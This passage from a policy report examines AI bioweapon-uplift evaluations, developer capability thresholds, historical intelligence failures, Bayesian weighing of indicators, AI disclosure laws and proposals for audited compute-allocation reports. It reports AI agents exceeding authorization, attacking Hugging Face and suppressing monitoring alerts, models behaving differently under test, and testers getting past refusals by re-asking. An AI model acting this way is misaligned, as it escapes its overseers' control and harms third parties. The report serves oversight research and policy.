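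Written tests from the same period make the models look far more hazardous. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best ones scored up to 60% higher than biologists with PhDs on open-ended questions. The odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

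Part of the discrepancy probably comes from skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Better models could remove that obstacle even if no one finds a new way to teach manual skills.

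The trial is good evidence that a model with expert-level scores does not necessarily turn a beginner into a virologist, but it is much weaker evidence about the hazard from models released since. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained scientist, who could recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question.

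### Developers' own thresholds

A developer can test its model without safeguards, which most outsiders can't do, so the developer's findings are often the best public evidence of hazard. Anthropic uses one threshold for help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making novel ones (CB-2).

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's performance differed only modestly from that of Mythos 5.1, and it had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

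A model below CB-2 can still be very dangerous. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, but also that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because the CB-2 threshold is high. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to define CB-2 in terms of helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer wording requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

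Anthropic calls this change a clarification, but a model that gives significant help to well-resourced groups might have crossed the threshold under the old wording. An analyst who sees several models in a row below CB-2 shouldn't conclude that the hazard has stayed the same.

Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind these judgments. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, MCNAIR examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic's assessment depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Other laboratories can't easily repeat a test that depends on a particular group of experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

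The system card for Opus 5.5 also cites external testing, but that testing doesn't support the judgment about weapons. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

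### Why outside tests can understate the hazard

Tests of a model's public version measure the model and its safeguards together. If Fable 5 refuses a question about a toxin, the refusal shows that a safeguard worked on that question, but the underlying model may well be able to answer it. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, might answer. Determined users can also get past safeguards. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the expert effort needed to find them differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

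A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. An outsider who ran the same general biology test in July and September could have seen a large improvement that came entirely from the change to the safeguard classifier.

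Developers can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models after release. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Publishing the weights of a model with hazardous abilities therefore gives almost anyone with enough chips access to them.

Developers avoid the problem of refusals by testing special versions of their models. Anthropic, for example, measured how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Someone with only the public version couldn't reliably repeat this test.

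A short test may also miss what a skilled user could achieve with better tools. On one software benchmark in late 2024, AISI found that the best outside tools raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic setup. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

Outsiders can't test models they can't access. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. Canceling a release doesn't delete the model, but an inventory of public models would omit it. This model became known through press reports, and other unreleased models may go unreported.

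Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) raises the same problem. It includes notes on unreleased models and discusses a "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. The label suggests that outsiders may learn that a model exists without learning its name.

Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test even when it is described in detail. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Keeping the results private ensures that the model hasn't seen the answers, but it also prevents anyone except OpenAI from running the test.

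### Iraq's aluminum tubes

Intelligence agencies have had the same difficulty with other technologies with both civilian and military uses. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts believed they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The US government's National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 reported that most agencies saw the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was restarting its enrichment program.

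Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, disagreed. The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges. They were 81 mm across, the same diameter as an artillery rocket Iraq already made from the same alloy. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had seriously tried to restart its nuclear program since 1991.

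The CIA's analysts had good evidence that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges, perhaps after some modification, but they gave too little weight to how well the tubes fitted the rocket. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb also criticized the Army's rocket specialists, who had judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets even though an American rocket used the same grade of aluminum.

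UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so it had a reason to hide the purchase even if it wanted them for rockets. Its secrecy still added to the suspicion. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, and many read the new evidence determined not to repeat that mistake. The Department of Energy's disagreement about the tubes was easier to dismiss because the department accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was probably restarting the program.

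### A Soviet weapons program behind civilian work

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and vaccines. It did produce civilian goods, but its main purpose was to secretly develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

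Western governments suspected some Soviet sites but did not understand the size or organization of the biological weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the program was about 15 years old.

Analysts had one major clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1994, Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. But because the laboratory was military, even analysts who drew the right conclusion about the accident had little reason to look for a much larger program in civilian institutes.

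Satellite images were of limited use because vaccine and weapons factories can both have large fermentation tanks, secure laboratories and refrigerated stores. The civilian work was also real, so confirming that an institute made vaccines did not rule out that it also made weapons. Because the convention had no inspection system, a lack of evidence of weapons work was a poor reason to be confident that there was none.

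When American and British experts got inside several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they found equipment that civilian research could not easily explain, including a chamber for explosive tests. A hazardous AI project might have no such revealing equipment, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a model for designing weapons. The two projects may differ only in their training data, instructions and tests, all of which are files.

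### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's mind:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there is a hazardous program ÷ chance of it if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the probability estimate. The ratio is high only when the evidence is much more likely to appear if the program exists than if it doesn't.

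Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% probability that a large AI developer has a secret program to build a model for causing severe harm. The numbers here are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if program exists | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data center above 100 MW | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 2.1% |
| An unexplained order for specialized laboratory equipment | 30% | 3% | 10 | 17% |
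| An insider gives details that others confirm | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 86% |
| No insider comes forward | 70% | 99.9% | 0.70 | 1.4% |

A large data center is very weak evidence of a hazardous program because nearly every large developer has one. Among 1,000 such developers, 20 would have a hazardous program and 980 would not. About 20 of those with a program and 931 of those without one would have a large data center. Of these 951 developers, about 2.1% would have a hazardous program, compared with 2% of the original 1,000.

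Collecting more evidence of the same kind doesn't help much. Five independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would raise the probability from 2% to only 2.4%. In practice, indicators of size aren't independent, since a developer with a large data center will also have many chips, a big substation and a long list of job openings. Together, these indicators should probably count for little more than any one of them alone.

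This evidence is no stronger for an analyst who starts out more suspicious. An analyst who starts at 20% should move only to 20.7% after finding the data center. If that analyst ends up certain, the certainty came from the starting assumption. Something similar happened with the aluminum tubes. Their size fitted rockets better than centrifuges, so a careful comparison should have lowered the probability that they were for a nuclear program.

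The last row resembles Biopreparat before 1989. If insiders reveal only 30% of hazardous programs, silence lowers the probability that one exists from 2% to 1.4%, which is far from ruling it out. A government that guards its secrets well might reduce the 30% to 5%, and silence would then barely lower the probability.

Even when the evidence is strong, the conclusion depends on the starting probability. If it were 0.1% instead of 2%, the insider's account would raise it to 23%. That justifies an investigation, but an analyst who announced that the program existed would probably be wrong.

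### Which real indicators discriminate best

The table ranks real indicators roughly from most to least informative about the question each one bears on. The ranking is a judgment, because there are too few known hazardous AI programs to measure how often each indicator appears when such a program exists and when none does.

| Indicator | Question it bears on | Why it is strong or weak |
|---|---|---|
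| Independent test of a model without safeguards | Model | Measures the hazard directly |
| Published weights of a model known to be hazardous | Access | The developer can't withdraw them |
| Insider's account that others can confirm | Intent | Rare without a real program |
| Developer's admission that a model crossed a threshold | Model | Usually costly to make |
| Records of users seeking hazardous help | Access, intent | Many requests have innocent explanations |
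| Unusual purchases, laboratories or specialists | Intent | Safety testing and medical research need them too |
| Developer's statement that a model is below a threshold | Model | The developer benefits from saying so |
| High score on a general index | Model | Hazards can differ at the same score |
| Secrecy | Intent | Normal for commercial developers |
| Chips, power and total staff | Resources; almost nothing about intent | Common to all large developers |

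Records of use are less conclusive than they seem. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Much legitimate research on dangerous diseases fits that description. Such records are still better evidence than the size of a data center, because an investigator can follow up on the particular person and work they concern.

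Job advertisements are hard to interpret. A company that advertises for an expert on chemical weapons could be building such weapons, but it could equally want someone to check whether its models help other people build them. It would be more useful to know where the person works, what equipment they have, and whether the work has a credible public explanation.

Some indicators become weaker as civilian developers expand into new fields. Inc. Russia reports that Tencent plans autonomous laboratories where AI systems run complex experiments from beginning to end. Hindustan Times describes a new British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Laboratory robots at an AI company would once have been surprising, but if every large developer has them in a few years, they will be weak evidence of a dangerous capability.

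Several indicators together can be much stronger evidence than any one of them if civilian work doesn't normally produce the combination. Secrecy, biology research and government contracts are all normal at AI companies. A biology team that stops publishing, moves to a closed military site and buys equipment its stated project doesn't need would be much more unusual. An analyst would still have to look for an ordinary explanation, such as work on vaccines for soldiers, and estimate how often that kind of project would look the same from outside.

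Chip counts are more useful for ruling out capabilities than for supporting accusations. A group with 100 H100e would need decades to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, even if its chips ran at full rated speed, but it could still download an open-weight model or train a small one on genetic data.

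## Finding out what developers are already required to disclose

Developers know many of the facts that outside analysts have to infer, such as how large a training run was or how an unreleased model performed in tests. The European Union and several American states now require them to disclose some of this information. But most of these laws concern safety practices rather than chips or staff, and regulators keep much of what they receive confidential.

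### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company in the world that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which places it in a stricter category for models with "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100e would pass it in about a day and a half, so the leading developers' main models are almost certainly covered.

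Developers must also document each model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Open-weight models are exempt unless they have systemic risk. An official can ask for a number that Epoch AI can sometimes estimate only to within a factor of 10 or more. Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so outsiders can't get the number from them.

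The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. It also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's inclusion suggests that it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, although the Commission can add models for other reasons. This adds little information, since Epoch's list already covers many models that probably exceeded that threshold.

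The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to obey the Act.

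The Act is less clear about models that a company never sells or releases. One of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) exempts models used for purely internal processes, but it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so lawyers could argue for either reading.

A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, covers data centers. Subodha Kumar, a business professor, says in TechTarget's *Regulation watch* that operators above a certain power demand must report their energy performance. The threshold is 500 kW of computing equipment, far below the size that satellites can reliably find. Operators report their IT power and energy use. These figures would make most estimates from cooling fans unnecessary, but the EU publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

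### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

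Outside estimates are often too rough to show whether a model exceeds the threshold. For example, the two published estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on either side of it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller company's report has to include little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework and explain any material change to it within 30 days. Developers don't have to mention chips, data centers,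 training compute or the number of researchers in either document.

These reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would therefore have postponed any public report on it, however capable the model was. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request.

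Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers have to rely on the company's description of what it removed, although an investigator could later check the full text.

### The incidents that SB 53 leaves out

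Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature an annual anonymized summary of these incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law uses that term only for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

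In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. No injuries or damage on the scale of $1 billion have come to light, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if its agents' behavior met the law's test for deception, and whether it did is open to argument.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents of losing control of agents during tests, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80.

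If those numbers are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. They are allegations, however, and the two counts may define incidents differently. For example, OpenAI could have publicly described several related escapes as one incident. A company spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even so, the comparison is one of the few available measures of how much outsiders miss, and the higher number came from a state investigation rather than routine reporting.

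### How well California can check what it is told

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, and also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

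The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. Anthropic took in that much about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Bad publicity or a court order would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

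The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a detailed study of SB 53 in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a response to a dilemma. If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves it to companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies some power to check. The hope is that the evidence will lead to better rules later.

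Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but find that California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation of models, improve reporting of serious incidents to the government, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They stress that choices made now about which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first will shape the system for years. The "trust" half of the law seems to be further along than the "verify" half, which supports much of what Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted a year earlier.

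After finishing their work on the study, two of its writers joined organizations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, which the law regulates, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

California has passed two more laws that could improve the checking, though neither requires developers to be audited. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors companies can choose to hire. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, a court can treat the audit as relevant evidence, but not as proof either way. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 1, 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a public registry and meet independence standards starting in 2029.

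On November 18, California's government proposed going much further. Its recommendations include state safety standards and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, notes that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. They would also have to report every quarter how they divide their compute.

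None of this is law yet. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect immediately with a two-thirds vote, or in about three months by passing it in a special session.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed closely follows California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but New York gives developers less time to report an incident, only 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Because the same companies do business in both states, New York may learn of some incidents well before California does.

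Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which requires independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California removed from its own bill. Illinois is therefore the most likely source of the first evidence on whether outside audits of safety practices find things that developers leave out of their own reports.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. Such frameworks do little to help an analyst count chips, because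 they describe how a company manages risk, not how much computing power it has.

### Federal arrangements

The federal government came closest to requiring an inventory of compute in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster threshold is about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed, so a single building at Stargate Abilene would have been well above it. The reports would have gone to the government, not the public. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the department never adopted the rule.

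In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House has decided to keep the framework secret. Days after the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

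Taking part is legally voluntary, but companies have reasons to cooperate. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. About 100 organizations received early access to models, and the government has not published how it chose them. The public can see that a release was late or limited, but not what the reviewers found or which test, if any, the model failed.

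The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but courts can't enforce those promises. Bills in Congress would add audits, transparency duties and incident reports. State laws are therefore the main source of mandatory safety disclosures in the United States, but they may face a federal challenge. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

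### What is public

The table shows what a leading developer had to disclose in late 2026. It uses SB 53 to represent the state laws because New York's and Illinois's are similar. "Public" means anyone can see the information, and "regulator only" means officials receive it or can request it.

| Item | EU law | California SB 53 | US permits and securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Not required | Not required | Not required |
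| Sites | Regulator only; totals public | Not required | Public in part, through permits |
| Training compute | Regulator only | Not required | Not required |
| Compute allocation | Not required | Not required | Not required; spending gives clues |
| Staff | Not required | Not required | Public totals, if the company sells shares to the public |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Regulator only; some summaries public | Public, as summaries | Not required |
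| Internal use | Regulator only, if covered at all | Regulator only | Not required |
| Incidents | Regulator only | Regulator only; unnamed totals from 2027 | Only if important to investors |

No law in the table requires a developer to publish how many chips it uses, how much compute it used for a model or how it divides its compute, so there are still no official figures to replace outside estimates or check them against. California requires more disclosure about dangerous capabilities. A large developer that releases a frontier model there must publish at least a summary of its own tests for them.

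### What companies disclose beyond these laws

Securities filings are the most useful additional source on a developer's resources, because the law penalizes companies that mislead investors. Anthropic's S-1 gave firm figures for its staff and compute spending, but not for its chips. A company has to publish such a filing only when it sells shares to the public, so analysts know about OpenAI's finances mostly from leaks.

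System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, contain more information about capabilities. SB 53 lets developers use a system card as the transparency report, so California law now requires part of what they used to disclose voluntarily. Leading developers still disclose much more than the law requires. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, for instance, gives results on individual cyber tests, although the law requires only summaries. Developers still choose their own tests, which makes it hard to compare two companies' cards.

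The best-known measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models and how they build them. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40, down from an average of 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers revised the questions and assessed a somewhat different group of companies, so the drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure. The scores also predate SB 53, so they can't show whether the law has helped.

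Companies may disclose very little even when a law calls for more. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics. These include the number of data points, which could help an analyst estimate training compute, but the law accepts general ranges. A legal analysis on Mondaq found that OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed every topic without naming a single dataset. Other developers had apparently published nothing when the analysis was written.

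### Trade secrets and security

Developers' main objection to wider disclosure is that competitors would learn from it. Mondaq's analysis explains that how a company selects, combines and cleans its training data can be a valuable secret. A rival might work out the company's training strategy from a detailed description. xAI has sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its property in violation of the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to give up trade secrets.

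This is a good argument against publishing a list of datasets, but a weaker one against publishing total compute. Knowing how many gigawatts Anthropic has doesn't help anyone build Claude, and competitors already have rough figures, as OpenAI's memo to its investors showed.

More detailed figures could seriously harm the companies that disclose them. If a company suddenly moved a fifth of its research compute to one new method, a rival that learned of it might guess that the method works. Reporting ranges or broad categories, delaying publication, or reporting only to a regulator would reduce this risk. But if the reports were confidential, outsiders would have to rely on the regulator to read them carefully and act on them, and California's emergency office is new to this work.

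Governments and developers also worry about security, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker. De Mooy accepts that some technical findings should be classified, but argues that the existence, length and outcome of a review should not be. She points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the performance limits for chips and encryption so that companies know their obligations, but keeps its assessment methods secret.

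De Mooy acknowledges that publishing a compute threshold lets a developer plan its training to stay just below it. Post-training can also add dangerous abilities without using enough compute to cross the threshold. She therefore recommends using compute only to decide which models need a closer look, and combining it with direct tests of what they can do. Officials could keep those tests secret so that developers can't train for them, and still publish how many models they reviewed and what they decided.

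Keeping data centers secret gives less protection than it seems to, because Epoch AI has already located many of the largest from public evidence and a foreign intelligence service can probably find more. Such a service would learn little from a site's published total power. Floor plans, guard arrangements and the location of model weights are more sensitive, but an inventory need not include them.

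Disclosures can also be used against developers in court. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's announcement that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. A developer that had found the same problem and kept quiet would have given him less evidence. As long as most incident reporting is voluntary, such lawsuits may discourage the candor that regulators want. A broader reporting duty on every large developer would reduce that problem, provided that someone can detect companies that don't comply.

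## Designing and auditing a public report of compute use

No law yet requires developers to publish how they divide their compute, although California's November 2026 proposal would require quarterly reports on it. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has designed such a report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 10, 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how much compute they use for improving AI, for safety research and for serving customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, describes four steps for producing and checking such a report.

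### Why a slowdown would depend on these reports

The main purpose of the reports is to make "pacing" possible, which is Lifland's term for any intervention that delays when AI reaches a given level of capability. He argues that a developer could break almost any pacing rule by using unmonitored chips.

A rule might require a developer to wait several months before using a new model in its own research. To enforce it, an auditor has to know which jobs are internal, which model each job uses, and whether the developer has chips that don't appear in its records. Hidden chips would also weaken a rule that developers must monitor their AI agents, because a developer could switch off the monitoring on those chips.

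*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the four-step proposal, generalizes the argument. A developer can slow down by using fewer resources, such as compute or labor, or by adopting a safeguard that makes its resources less productive. Either way, it could ignore the restriction on part of its compute and misreport that part.

This is a good argument that an enforcer needs a complete list of a developer's compute, but a less convincing one for classifying all the research done with that compute. For example, a rule that requires approval for very large training runs needs only a reliable way to detect those runs.

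Lifland replies that delaying only training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, which could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed, and a foreign government could steal the unused discoveries in the meantime. Spending data support his point that research would continue, since final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. A rule that covered only those runs would have left most of the research untouched.

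Lifland accepts that the reports don't have to be public, since an auditor could enforce a rule with private ones. But publication would let competitors see that a company had slowed down, which might make them more willing to do the same. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

Larsen and Dean would use the reports to enforce a cap on the share of compute each developer uses for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to prepare a more durable policy. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also recommends a hard cap on research compute, which would require similar records to enforce.

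### From a log to a published report

First, the developer logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours used, the chip type, the time, and details that depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | Who is recorded | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs or agents it started |
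| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model; number of tokens; transcript, if the developer may keep it; whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The access key | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model; number of tokens; transcript, if the developer may keep it; the work monitored |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. Without these links, an auditor who found an unexplained experiment might not be able to trace it to a person or project.

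The second step converts the GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100e-hours, and classifies the jobs. Dean and Larsen's example database includes a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips, the equivalent of 4,000 GPUs running for a day. At 2.53 H100e per chip, that is about 243,000 H100e-hours, or 0.07% of what a fleet of one million H100e provides in two weeks.

The conversion can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer does research on GB200s and serves customers on the same number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Research accounts for half of the raw chip-hours but 79% of the H100e-hours, because each Trainium2 counts as only 0.66 H100e. A company could therefore report a much lower research share by choosing a different conversion, without changing how it uses its chips.

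Dean and Larsen would use both AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. They count work as "capabilities" if it helps make AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This category includes experiments with algorithms and data, training better models, and running models to help with either. The developer would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that aren't yet in use.

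The table shows their two example reports, one for a developer today and one after it has moved compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | About 1% |
| Other work serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
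| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean's caption describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the first column adds up to 100% only if the two are separate. Their page also gives capabilities totals of 66% before and 20% after, and the table's figure of about 1% in the second column comes from those totals.

The numbers are invented, but the first column is realistic. Anthropic's S-1 filing shows that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. A report of this kind would separate safety research from capabilities research, which the filing doesn't do. The example has no separate line for the developer's internal use of its own models. Most of that use is probably in the two research lines, but it would be worth showing separately because it has been growing fast.

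The third step is to publish a report, for example every two weeks. Each report would include the compute allocation, an explanation of the method, the chip conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

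A sample of 30 is large enough to catch widespread misclassification. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one misclassified project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% in one report, but at least one such project would almost certainly appear over a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognize the project as misclassified from a description that the developer would probably have written.

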